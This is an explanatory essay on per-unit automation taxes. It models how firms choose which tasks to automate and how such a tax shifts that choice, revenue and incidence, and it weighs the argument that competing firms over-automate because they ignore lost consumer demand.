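# Taxing automation: how a per-unit tax changes firms' decisions and who pays for it

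## How a firm chooses what to automate, and what a per-unit tax changes

An automation tax charges firms for using machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do. A per-unit tax is a fixed amount for each task automated, whatever the machine costs and whatever the firm earns. Automation taxes are popularly called "robot taxes", a term that covers very different measures. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of a token tax (a tax on the units of text or data that an AI model processes or produces), counts higher corporate tax rates, payroll tax reform and a levy on automation-related layoffs as robot taxes.

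Governments might want a per-unit tax on automation to slow the replacement of workers or to raise money. These aims conflict at the extreme, because a tax high enough to stop automation raises nothing. How well a given rate serves either aim depends on how firms decide what to automate.

### The firm's decision

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a firm as a list of tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w, and a machine does the same task, with the same output, for a cost c, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. The cost c should cover more than the price of the software. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes the cost of computing, of failed attempts that the machine has to repeat, and of the time a person spends reviewing and correcting the result. In that paper's model, a firm hands a task to AI only if the total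 is no higher than the cost of having a person do it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rank tasks from the easiest to integrate to the hardest and give each a place z between 0 and 1. The integration cost of the task at place z is kz, so k is the rate at which that cost rises along the ranking. The firm automates the easiest tasks first, and the automation rate α is the share of tasks it automates. If every task were equally easy to integrate, a firm with a positive saving would automate all of them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) use a similar ranking, based on how productive people are in each task relative to machines, and their firms also automate up to a cutoff.

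Adding up the savings and subtracting the integration costs gives the firm's gain:

gain per task position = sα − (k/2)α²

A task position is one place on the firm's list, whether a worker or a machine fills it. The second term is the sum of the costs kz for z from 0 to α, which is the area of a triangle with base α and height kα.

Now look only at the last task. Automating it saves s and costs kα. As long as s is larger, the firm gains by going one task further; once kα is larger, it has gone too far. It therefore stops where

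s = kα, which gives α = s/k.

Economists call this a first-order condition: the firm stops where the last task's gain equals its cost.

If the wage is 1, the machine cost is 0.3, k = 1 and the price of the firm's product does not change, automating a task saves 0.7 before integration costs. The task at place 0.2 costs 0.2 to integrate, so automating it leaves the firm 0.5 better off. The net gain falls to 0.1 at place 0.6, and at place 0.8 the firm would lose 0.1. The firm therefore automates up to α = 0.7 and keeps people in the remaining 30 percent of positions. Per task position, it saves 0.49 in wages net of machine costs and spends 0.245 on integration, so it gains 0.245 compared with using no machines.

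This analysis depends mostly on the assumption that the cost of automation climbs. The straight line kz is used for simplicity, but the general shape has better support. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) measures how the cost of a computer-vision system grows with the accuracy a firm demands. Each further gain in accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing, and the step from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than the steps before it. A firm can leave a task to people, automate all of it, or automate part of it and stop where the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves. Across 420 tasks in 263 occupations, the paper calculates that firms acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks, mostly through partial automation.

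This supports the model only by analogy, because their costs rise within a task, while k describes how costs rise from one task to the next. They also find that firms would automate much more if many of them shared one system and split its development cost, which corresponds to a lower k in the notation used here.

### What the tax changes

Let the government charge τ for each automated task. The last task still saves s, but it now costs the firm kα + τ. The stopping point moves to

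s − τ = kα, which gives α = (s − τ)/k.

The tax affects the firm's decision in the same way as a τ increase in the machine's cost. Each extra 0.1 of tax lowers the automation rate by 0.1/k, so the tax has less effect when integration costs climb more steeply. A tax of 0.3 lowers the rate by 30 percentage points if k = 1 and by 15 if k = 2.

In the worked example, the tax of 0.3 lowers α from 0.7 to 0.4. The firm pays 0.3 on each of the 40 percent of tasks it still automates, or 0.12 averaged over all its tasks. It also loses the savings from automating the tasks between 0.4 and 0.7. Those savings fall from 0.3 at 0.4 to zero at 0.7, an average of 0.15, so over 30 percent of tasks they total 0.045. Together, the tax and the lost savings take 0.165 from the firm, about two-thirds of what it gained from automation before the tax.

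Suppose a firm has 100 task positions, each with a wage of $50,000 a year, and would automate 70 of them without a tax. With a tax of $15,000 per automated position, it automates only 40. It pays $600,000 in tax and forgoes $225,000 in savings from the 30 positions it would otherwise have automated.

The government collects 0.12 of the firm's loss and could return it as a rebate, a payment whose size does not depend on how much the firm automates. The firm would still choose α = 0.4, because the rebate does not change the gain from automating one more task, and it would still be worse off by 0.045, which nobody receives. Whether society should count that 0.045 as a loss depends on whether the 30 tasks that stay with workers bring some benefit that the firm ignored, and most of the argument over automation taxes is about that.

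The forgone savings equal τ²/2k, so they are tiny for small taxes. A tax of 0.1 keeps 10 percent of tasks with workers and costs the firm only 0.005 in lost savings. The tasks that a small tax returns to workers are ones the firm was nearly indifferent about automating, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "so-so" automation. They therefore design their own automation tax as an extra charge on machines only in tasks beyond a chosen cutoff. In the worked example, a charge of 0.3 on tasks past place 0.4 would also stop the firm at 0.4, but it would raise no money and cost the firm only the 0.045 in lost savings. However, the authority would have to know which tasks lie past the cutoff. An ordinary per-unit tax requires only a count, but the firm also pays it on tasks it would have automated anyway.

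Revenue per task position is the rate times the automated share:

revenue = τ(s − τ)/k

A higher tax rate raises more revenue from each automated task but leaves fewer automated tasks to tax. The slope of the revenue curve is (s − 2τ)/k, so revenue peaks at τ = s/2, which is 0.35 in the example.

| Tax per task (τ) | Automation rate (α) | Revenue | Forgone savings | Firm's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
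| 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.045 | 0.165 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.0613 | 0.1838 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

Taxes of 0.1 and 0.6 raise the same revenue, but the higher tax destroys 36 times as much of the savings from automation. A government that cared only about revenue would never set the tax above 0.35, because revenue falls as the tax rises past that point. It might accept that loss if it wanted to keep people in their jobs.

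The analysis so far assumes the firm has not yet automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that automation involves large sunk costs and is hard to undo. If the firm had already reached α = 0.7 and could not recover its integration spending, a new tax of 0.3 would not lead it to rehire anyone, because each machine would still save 0.7 a year and cost only 0.3 in tax. The firm would keep its machines and pay 0.21 per task position. The same tax rate would still constrain its decisions about automating further tasks. A tax introduced after firms have automated therefore raises more revenue and reduces automation less than the formula implies, at least until the machines and software need replacing.

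### Where a tax changes nothing, or everything

The automation rate cannot exceed 1, which matters when integration is easy. Suppose the saving stays at 0.7 and k falls to 0.3. The formula s/k now gives more than 2, so the firm automates every task, and even the hardest leaves a net gain of 0.4. A tax of 0.1 or 0.3 changes no decision and only transfers money from the firm to the government. Once τ passes 0.4, the firm quickly hands tasks back to people. It automates two-thirds of the tasks at a tax of 0.5 and none at 0.7. Revenue peaks at a tax of 0.4.

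A firm can also be at such a corner while still employing many workers, if technology rather than cost limits automation. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) assume that machines can do every task below a threshold and none above it, and are strictly cheaper than workers wherever they can be used. In their scenarios, each newly automated task initially saves 20 percent of its cost. They do not study an automation tax, but their model implies that, at given wages, a charge smaller than that saving would leave every automated task automated. Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a footnote that if available technology limits automation in their own model, the last automated task may be well worth automating, and their argument for discouraging it may fail.

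The evidence does not settle which description fits AI. In calculations by Li and colleagues, cost determines where many firms stop automating. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) instead infers that cost plays an immaterial part in what firms automate, and that model ability and the value of the task matter more. It covers businesses that use Anthropic's Claude models through a paid programming interface, where heavier tasks cost more. Typical computing and mathematical tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but still dominate usage. However, this compares different tasks, and the costlier ones may be worth more. It does not show what the same firms would do if the price of a given task rose.

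Start-up costs produce a different kind of jump. Esposito and Zhang note that if a firm must first make a fixed integration investment, its savings have to cover that too. If the worked example includes a fixed cost of 0.1 per task position, the untaxed gain of 0.245 covers it. With a tax of 0.3, the gain is only 0.08, so the firm does not automate. The automation rate drops from roughly 45 percent to zero at a tax of about 0.25. Averaged across many firms with different start-up costs, the rate would fall smoothly as the tax rises, but more steeply than α = (s − τ)/k.

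Automation stops when τ = s, because even the easiest task then saves nothing after tax. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, derives the equivalent rate for a firm that pays a constant cost per unit of automation in addition to the rising cost. For that firm, the lowest tax that stops automation equals the benefit of the first step minus the constant cost, so it is lower than the gross saving.

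### Per-unit, profit and percentage taxes compared

Bayraktar's version is useful for comparing taxes because it lets the firm's payment to the government depend on automation in any way. The payment affects the firm's choice only through how much it rises when the firm automates a little more. Under a per-unit tax, it rises by τ for each additional unit of automation, regardless of how much the firm already automates.

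A tax on pure profit, by contrast, can raise a great deal of money from firms that automate without making them automate less. Suppose the government takes 25 percent of profit. One more automated task brings in 25 percent less after tax, but the after-tax cost of integrating it is also 25 percent lower, because the firm deducts that cost from taxable profit. Both sides of s = kα shrink by the same factor, so α stays at s/k. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas stress this because people often treat taxes on capital income as if they were robot taxes.

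The cancellation depends on what counts as profit. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the normal return on an investment, which is the minimum that makes it worth undertaking, from the rent, which is anything above that. Taxing the normal return makes some investments not worth making, but taxing only the rent does not. In theory, a cash-flow tax falls only on rents if firms can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately and cannot also deduct interest. In practice, the government would have to treat losses and gains symmetrically, which is hard to arrange, and some high returns that look like rent are a reward for risk.

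Actual corporate taxes fall short of this, and Acemoglu and colleagues give the formula for the gap. If the firm can deduct only part of a machine's cost, the tax makes machines more expensive relative to workers, whose wages it deducts in full. If the profit tax is 25 percent and the deductions are worth 80 percent of the machine's cost, the firm decides as if the machine cost 0.8/0.75, or about 1.07, times its price. In the worked example, c rises from 0.3 to 0.32 and α falls from 0.70 to 0.68. With full deduction, the effect is zero. If the firm also borrows to buy the machine and deducts the interest, the tax system can subsidise the machine.

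A percentage tax on machine cost at rate t adds tc to the cost of each automated task, so α = (s − tc)/k. In the example, a 20 percent tax adds 0.06 and lowers the automation rate to 0.64. Matching the per-unit tax of 0.3 would take a rate of 100 percent. The percentage tax also adds less per task as AI gets cheaper, while the saving from automation grows. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of running a model of given quality falls by about 71 percent a year. If c fell that much, from 0.3 to 0.087, the 20 percent tax would add less than 0.02 per task, and matching the per-unit tax of 0.3 would take a rate of about 345 percent.

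However, firms move to better models over time, and the same study estimates that the average price buyers pay falls by only 17 percent a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that the price of a given level of performance drops by a factor of five to ten each year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of three to eighteen because they are larger and reason at greater length. For a firm that always moves to the newest model, tc may not fall at all.

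The simple model gives every task the same c, but in Esposito and Zhang's model tasks differ in how much computing they need. The last task a firm automates is therefore always one whose computing bill is almost as high as the labour cost it saves. A 20 percent tax on computing adds nearly a fifth of that labour cost to the bill, however cheap computing becomes, because firms respond to cheaper computing by automating tasks that need more of it. So as computing gets cheaper, a percentage tax loses its effect mainly when the obstacles to further automation are costs it doesn't cover, such as reorganising the work or staff time for checking. If the obstacle is the cost of computing itself, the tax keeps its effect until firms run out of tasks to automate.

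### Output, and who ends up poorer

Depending on how the law counts units, a per-unit tax can affect how much a firm produces and what it charges, as well as its choice between workers and machines. In the basic model, the firm has a fixed number of tasks and produces a fixed amount. But suppose output can vary and the law charges τ times the automated share, α, times output. With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.4, each extra unit the firm sells adds 0.12 to its tax bill. The tax is then partly a tax on output, so the firm has a reason to produce less or charge more even if it doesn't plan to change its automation rate.

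The effect is stronger when machines are more productive than the workers they replace, a case that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add to their model. If a machine produces 50 percent more than a worker, a firm that has automated 40 percent of its tasks produces 20 percent more than before. A tax on the automated share times output then comes to 0.144 per task position, compared with 0.12 for a tax on automated tasks, because the firm pays tax on the extra output as well as on the replacement of workers.

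In the worked example, the owners bear the entire 0.165 because the product price and the wage are fixed. If these can change, buyers and workers may bear part of it. Economists use the word incidence for who ends up poorer because of a tax, and pass-through for the part of the tax that reaches buyers as a higher price. Incidence can differ greatly from who legally pays the tax. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Suárez Serrato and Zidar, based on changes in corporate taxes across US counties, that workers bear 35 percent of a tax that companies pay. The total burden of an automation tax is larger than the revenue it raises. In the example, the cost of producing one unit rises from 0.755 to 0.92, and only 0.12 of that increase goes to the government. How much of the increase falls on buyers, workers and owners depends on competition and on how wages and investment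 adjust.

Four positions on whether to levy such a tax start from this firm but disagree about what its calculation leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that each firm ignores the spending its rivals lose when it lays workers off, so a per-task tax could make both owners and workers better off. Acemoglu and colleagues hold that the tax system already favours machines over labour, and Beraja and Zorzi, in *Inefficient Automation*, add that firms overlook how hard it is for displaced workers to borrow while they look for new work. On either account, automation goes too far without a corrective tax. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing robots or computing for as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces, because such taxes distort investment and taxes on consumption and rents can raise the money with less economic harm. Others defend a temporary tax to reduce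 inequality, kept in place until the routine workers who can no longer change occupation have retired.

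## The case that firms ignore the spending their layoffs remove

When a firm replaces a worker with software, the firm keeps the saving and the worker has less to spend. Most of the lost spending would have gone to other companies, so the firm has no reason to count it when deciding what to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas released a model of this problem in March 2026 and revised it in June. They conclude that competing firms automate so much that they damage their own profits, and that only a per-task tax, out of six policies, fully corrects the problem.

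### How one firm's layoffs reduce its rivals' sales

The model describes an industry of N identical firms, whose workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's own product. When a firm lays off a worker who earned w, a share η of that wage comes back through a new job, government benefits or some other source. The worker loses the remaining (1 − η)w, and the industry loses the part of it that the worker would have spent there:

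ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

This is the demand loss per task. For the firm in the worked example, w = 1 and c = 0.3. If λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, a laid-off worker loses 0.7 of income and the industry loses 0.35 of sales. In the basic version, owners spend nothing in the industry, so the wages they save do not return as sales.

Every firm makes the same fixed output, and the price settles where buyers' total spending just pays for all of it. Each firm therefore receives 1/N of whatever buyers spend. When one firm automates one more task, the industry's sales fall by ℓ, but its own sales fall by only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. The firm stops where the saving on the last task, less its own small loss of sales, equals the integration cost:

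s − ℓ/N = kα, which gives α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms could agree on a single automation rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole of ℓ:

joint optimum: α = (s − ℓ)/k

With seven firms and k = 1, each firm bears 0.05 of the 0.35 in sales it removes. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 35 percent.

Owners lose from this along with workers. When firms automate 65 percent of tasks, each saves 0.455 per task position in wages net of machine costs, spends 0.211 on integration and loses 0.228 in sales, so automation leaves it only 0.016 better off. At 35 percent, the gain would be 0.061. By racing each other to automate, the firms lose almost three-quarters of the profit automation could have brought them.

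Knowing this does not help an individual firm. Its rivals' layoffs lower its sales by the same amount whatever it does, so automating 65 percent is its best choice whether they automate everything or nothing. If one firm cut back to 35 percent while the other six stayed at 65, its gain of 0.016 would turn into a loss of 0.029.

In the starkest case, there are no integration costs and every firm automates everything, even though all of them would earn more if none did. This prisoner's dilemma requires the saving per task to be smaller than the demand loss. With λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the machine must cost more than 65 percent of the wage. The argument that automation as a whole makes firms poorer therefore applies to AI that is only somewhat cheaper than people. With much cheaper AI, firms gain from some automation, and the argument is about how much they automate.

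### The corrective tax

A corrective tax charges each firm for the harm it would otherwise ignore. The firm already bears ℓ/N of the demand loss, so the tax has to cover the remainder:

τ* = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, the tax is 0.30 per automated task. The firm then counts 0.05 of lost sales plus the tax on each task, a total of 0.35, and automates 35 percent of its tasks. Its profit reaches the joint optimum only if the government rebates the revenue. If the government keeps the revenue, owners are worse off than with no tax.

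The rate can be approximate. The lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the joint optimum, so a tax of 0.15, half the correct rate, recovers three-quarters of that profit. However, the government has to observe how much each firm automates, which rivals cannot do and tax authorities would find difficult.

A monopolist needs no tax, because it bears the full loss of sales that its layoffs cause. As the number of firms rises, each firm bears a smaller share of the loss from its own layoffs, so the corrective tax rises. The joint optimum is 0.35 throughout the table.

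| Number of firms | Share of the demand loss each firm bears | Automation rate without a tax | Corrective tax | Firm's untaxed gain from automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.35 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 2 | One half | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.046 |
| 7 | One seventh | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.016 |
| 35 | One thirty-fifth | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| Very many | Almost none | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |

With very many firms, competition uses up the entire gain from AI, and owners are no better off than if it had never arrived. The argument therefore applies more to fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of firms are replacing staff at once, than to dominant technology companies.

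The sign of the tax depends on η. If displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, η exceeds 1 and each layoff adds to demand. With η = 1.2, ℓ is −0.10 and the joint optimum is 80 percent automation, but firms stop at about 71 percent because most of the additional sales go to their rivals. The same formula gives a subsidy of about 0.09 per task.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in the near term, because research on past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. Their value of 0.3 is only illustrative, though, and the corrective tax would fall from 0.30 to 0.11 if displaced workers recovered 75 percent of their income. TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* (2026) reports on a paper in which Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell argue that any fixed policy is too fragile while even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers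 or complement them.

### Why other remedies do less in this model

A tax on profit doesn't change the automation rate because, as explained earlier, it shrinks the gain and the cost of automating the last task by the same factor. A universal basic income doesn't change the rate either. It raises total spending, so firms sell more, but one more layoff still reduces spending by ℓ because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they are employed. Over time, the higher profits may attract new firms, which reduces each firm's share of the demand loss and widens the gap.

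The basic-income advocate Scott Santens objects in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that this conclusion follows directly from treating the payment as a constant. He argues that people with a secure floor can retrain, hold out for a good job or start a business, all of which would raise η. He is right that the result covers only a basic income with no effect on what people do after a layoff, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they are not judging every design. His evidence that a basic income would raise η is weaker. He cites a study of Alaska's annual dividend, which found no effect on overall employment and some increase in part-time work. Those findings are evidence against the fear that people stop working, but they do not show that laid-off workers recover more of their pay.

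Retraining raises η more directly. If it lifts η from 0.3 to 0.6, ℓ falls to 0.20 and the joint optimum rises to 50 percent. Firms also automate slightly more, 67 percent instead of 65, because each layoff now reduces their own sales by less. The gap between firms' choice and the joint optimum narrows from 30 percentage points to 17, even though firms automate more, because a given amount of automation does less damage.

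Giving workers a share of profits also helps a little. When a layoff reduces the industry's sales, it also reduces the profits workers receive, so they spend less and sales fall further. Each firm therefore loses more from its own layoffs and automates less. But even if workers received all the profits, a firm in the example would lose only about 0.09 of sales per task instead of 0.05. It would still automate 61 percent of its tasks, so profit sharing would close only an eighth of the gap. A firm also wouldn't share profits to support demand, because for each dollar it gave its workers, they would spend 50 cents in the industry and the firm would get back about 7 cents.

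Firms might instead agree to automate less. Suppose four of the seven agree to maximise their joint profit. They cut automation to 50 percent, and their gain rises from 0.016 to 0.028 per task position. The three firms outside the agreement do not change their automation and gain 0.046, so each member would prefer to be outside. Members also cannot easily check each other's automation, or reverse it once a member has broken the agreement and spent the money.

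The claim that only a tax works is weakest for severance pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat it as a partial remedy because firms would still automate more than they would jointly choose. But having to pay severance also reduces the amount of automation firms would jointly choose, so this comparison uses a lower target than the original 35 percent. The paper's equations imply that a compulsory payment of about 0.32 per displaced worker would bring automation down to 35 percent. Such a payment works much like a per-task tax whose revenue goes directly to the people laid off.

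### When AI raises output or takes over every task

So far a machine has produced exactly as much as the worker it replaces. If it produces more, automating gives a firm more to sell. Buyers' total spending does not rise, so the additional revenue comes out of rivals' sales. Every firm has this incentive, and once they have all acted on it their market shares are back where they began. The corrective tax has to remove the incentive as well, which takes an additional charge of

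r(φ − 1)(1 − 1/N) / (1 + (φ − 1)α)

per automated task, where φ is the machine's output relative to a worker's, r is revenue per task position and α is the joint optimum. With r = 1 and seven firms, a machine that produces 10 percent more than a worker adds 0.08 to the tax. One that produces 50 percent more adds 0.36, which is more than the original 0.30.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that they add up incomes in money, so their measure misses the benefit to buyers when the same spending pays for more goods. They therefore do not claim that better AI makes society worse off overall. The missing benefit also weakens the case for the additional tax, which is meant to hold back an expansion that buyers would welcome.

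Once integration becomes easy enough, the tax has nothing to correct. In the example, competing firms automate fully once k falls to 0.65, but full automation is jointly optimal only once k falls to 0.35. Between those values the tax still works. At k = 0.5, a charge of 0.30 brings firms from full automation down to the joint optimum of 70 percent. Below 0.35, firms do what is jointly best without any tax. The lost wages are then a problem of distribution, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would address with a basic income funded by a profit tax.

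They add that even a government that cared about workers would want full automation at that point, because the cost saving has no limit while the demand loss does. But by their own definitions, the saving s = w − c can never exceed the wage. If λ stays at 0.5 and η at 0.3, and machines and integration are both free, a government that valued a dollar of wages as highly as a dollar of profit would still want no automation. If it also counted what buyers save through lower prices, it would want every task automated.

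### Is a lower price a loss?

Counting buyers' gains matters just as much in the basic model. Firms in that model make the same amount however many people they lay off, so lost demand can only lower the price. When automation rises from the joint optimum of 35 percent to the competitive level of 65 percent, the price of a unit falls by 0.105. Each firm's costs fall by only 0.06 per unit, so owners are 0.045 worse off. The revenue they lose is a transfer to buyers, who pay 0.105 less for the same goods, and the two groups together are 0.06 better off per unit.

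Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas nevertheless describe excessive automation as a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that is nobody's gain, because profits and wage income both fall. That is true of the money incomes of owners and workers, but it leaves out buyers with income from outside the industry, who benefit from the lower price. Workers buy the product too, but the lower price does not make up for their lost pay, because they lose 0.21 per task position, twice the whole price reduction.

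The combined net loss to workers, owners and buyers is 0.15, provided that the 30 percent of pay that displaced workers recover reflects what they produce in new jobs and that their idle time is worth nothing to them. This loss is real, but it comes from unused labour. The change in price cancels out of the sum, so the loss does not depend on the share of income that workers spend in the industry or on the number of firms. A monopolist would also ignore this loss, yet its tax under the formula ℓ(1 − 1/N) would be zero. If the concern is idle workers, the case for a tax has to rest on the harm that job loss does to them.

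If firms responded to weak sales by producing less instead of charging less, factories and staff would stand idle, and the lost demand would cause a real loss of its own. The basic model does not include this. Whether it happens depends on where the saved wages go and what the central bank does.

### Where the saved wages go

Economists have a standard reply to the fear that automation destroys demand. Brian Albrecht set it out in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), a response to a widely read Citrini Research scenario in which AI layoffs set off a crisis by 2028. He was not answering *The AI Layoff Trap*, whose first version appeared days later, but that paper shares the scenario's idea that layoffs reduce spending.

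Albrecht argues that every dollar of output is income to someone, so if labour's share falls, the owners' share rises. Owners then either spend the money or save it, and their savings finance investment such as data centres. He also argues that price changes limit the effect. When AI makes a service cheap, its customers have money left over for other things, and people move into work where their disadvantage against machines is smallest. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at personal care. To provide the care a person gives in an hour, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours, while the person gives up only one hour of coding, so people remain the cheaper choice for care.

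Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument requires only that income leave the industry, not that it vanish from the economy. They reply that wealthy owners already have the everyday goods they want, so they put additional profit into luxuries, savings and financial assets. Makers of mass-market goods cannot quickly switch their factories and brands to luxury products. This explains why those makers would suffer, but it does not show that the economy as a whole would, because other firms receive the money.

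They also add owners' spending to the model. If owners spend half of their profits in the industry, the same share as workers, the automation rate falls from 65 percent to about 61, and the joint optimum stays at 35. The effect is small because the last tasks a firm automates barely raise its profit. At 65 percent, replacing one more worker removes 0.35 of sales but adds only 0.05 to the owner's profit, so the owner has little extra to spend.

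That result also depends on the model's assumption that none of the money firms spend on automation returns to the industry as sales. On the last task, the firm stops paying a worker 1 and starts paying 0.3 for the machine and 0.65 for integration. Those payments become income for AI companies, their staff, and the engineers who rebuild the firm's processes. If these people spent as displaced workers used to, total demand would hardly change. In Bayraktar's rough check using proxy data for the United States, the demand that automation adds offsets most of the loss to exposed workers, although concentrated share ownership limits how much of the gains from AI is spent.

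The size of the tax also depends on how broadly the industry is defined. Call-centre workers spend almost nothing on call-centre services. If λ is 0.02 instead of 0.5, the demand loss within the industry is 0.014 per task, and the corrective tax is even smaller. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a single-industry model therefore understates the problem, since layoffs also reduce sales in other industries. Defining the industry to include most of the consumer economy makes λ large, but it also makes it harder to assume that saved wages, supplier payments and owners' spending all go outside the industry.

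Falling wages are another form of price adjustment. In the model, if layoffs pushed the wage down from 1 to 0.8, the saving per task would drop to 0.5 and the demand loss to 0.28. Firms would automate 46 percent of tasks against a joint optimum of 22 percent, so the gap would narrow from 30 percentage points to 24. It would close completely only if wages fell to the cost of the machine, and workers would then pay for the correction through lower wages.

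### When the central bank can respond

The most serious objection concerns interest rates, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas raise it themselves in an appendix. Automation shifts income towards owners, who save more of it than workers do. In an economy without frictions, the additional saving pushes interest rates down until businesses invest more or other households spend more, and total output recovers. Other firms gain the customers that the affected firms lost, so standard theory gives no reason for a corrective tax.

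Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this reasoning. They defend the tax only where the adjustment fails, and give two conditions for that failure. One is that interest rates are already near zero, so the central bank cannot lower them enough. The other is that displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings, so lower rates help them little.

This concession narrows the argument considerably. When interest rates are well above zero, a central bank can make up much of a shortfall in spending without measuring how much firms automate. Near zero, the case for the tax is stronger, but its size should depend on how much of the shortfall the central bank cannot offset. The formula ℓ(1 − 1/N) has no term for this because the model has no saving, investment or interest rate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the appendix as an argument about robustness, and they are working on a separate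 model of the whole economy.

The theory makes a testable prediction. Cheaper production normally raises profits, at least for a while, so mass layoffs and falling profits in the same industry at the same time would be hard to explain without something like the demand loss. Besides customer support, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this pattern in software services and in the back offices of banks, where regulators already collect detailed reports. They acknowledge that too few workers have been displaced so far to produce it, and they present the paper as identifying a vulnerability, not a current crisis.

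### Whether the correction has to be permanent

Even where the demand loss is real, it may not last. As displaced workers retrain and new occupations appear, η rises and the corrective tax falls. Spending the tax revenue on retraining could speed this up. But η can also fall as automation spreads, because workers from many firms may crowd into the same few vacancies, or a firm's reliance on AI may erode the skills of the people it later lays off. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) compares these two cases and finds that the corrective tax is the same in both when all firms are alike. The total effect on demand is equal, although one firm's layoffs slightly worsen every displaced worker's prospects in a crowded job market and greatly worsen those of the firm's own former workers when skills erode. When firms automate at different rates, skill erosion causes the larger loss.

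Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, criticise the model for covering only one period. In their alternative, a firm's choices today affect its options later. For example, a firm that replaces its junior staff saves money now but has nobody to promote when its senior staff retire. A firm that looks ahead will take that shortage into account even without a tax, because the shortage harms the firm itself.

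They also describe a small economy in which looking ahead protects demand. Two people and an AI share one unit of money. The first person can buy from the AI for a benefit of 100, but only once, because the AI never spends the money on people. Buying from the second person brings a benefit of only 5, but the first person gets the money back when the second person buys in return. Someone patient enough prefers to receive 5 repeatedly. Patience is enough here because there are only two people, so the money always returns. In an industry of many firms, a firm that keeps paying its workers gets back only a small fraction of that money, however patient it is. Foresight therefore does not remove the problem that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas identified.

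Another change to the model does alter the policy. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) studies local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI already and choose whether to keep a full team of specialists as well. The team is a fixed cost, but a firm that keeps one earns a wider margin on each dollar of sales because less of it goes to the AI supplier. Keeping the team is therefore more profitable than automating only if the market is large enough, which depends on how many other firms keep their teams.

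Suppose a firm with a team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales and pays $20 in salaries, while an automated firm keeps 70 cents and pays $10. If every firm has a team and sells $110, each earns a profit of $68 and would earn $67 by automating, so none automates. If every firm has automated and sells only $90, each earns $53 and would earn $52 by rebuilding its team, so none rebuilds. Both situations are stable, but every firm earns more in the first.

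In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, automating beyond the joint optimum is profitable whatever rivals do, so the tax has to remain for as long as the demand loss does. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a temporary transfer from automated firms to firms with teams is enough, similar to the credits that carmakers with few electric models buy from those with many. The transfer ends once the teams are back, because they then pay for themselves. If too few teams survive, rebuilding costs more than it is worth, and the best policy is to let firms finish automating. If the effect of local spending is too weak to change which option is cheaper, the model gives the same kind of result as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's.

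Local ownership of firms keeps profits at home, but it can make the trap more likely in this model, because automated firms still send a larger part of their revenue to an outside AI supplier. The assumption that this money is lost is easier to defend for a city than for a country. Local shops lose the money that goes to an AI company elsewhere, but it becomes income where the company and its shareholders are, and a national government setting an automation tax would have to count both the loss and the income.

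## The case that taxes and job-loss hardship already push firms to automate too much

A monopolist's layoffs reduce only its own sales, so it needs no corrective tax for lost demand, but it can still automate too much. The firm's saving per task, s = w − c, equals society's gain only if the wage matches the value of what the worker would otherwise do. The wage doesn't match that value when pay is taxed or when the worker earns more than they could elsewhere. Even if it does match, a firm that weighs this year's layoffs against later gains uses an interest rate at which laid-off workers cannot borrow, so it gives too little weight to their immediate losses.

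### When the saving is only a tax

Suppose a job costs a firm $50,000 a year, of which taxes take 25.5 percent, or $12,750. The worker keeps $37,250 and would not do the job for less. If an untaxed machine does the same work for $37,250, the firm saves $12,750 by installing it. Society saves nothing, because the machine uses resources worth as much as the worker's time. The firm's gain is the tax the government no longer collects. If the machine cost $45,000 instead, the firm would still gain $5,000 and the government would lose $12,750, so society would be $7,750 worse off.

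In the worked example, where the wage is 1, c = 0.3 and k = 1, the cost of the machine and its integration reaches 0.745, the value of the worker's time, at place 0.445 on the list. The firm automates up to 0.70, so for about a quarter of its tasks, the machine costs more than the worker's time is worth.

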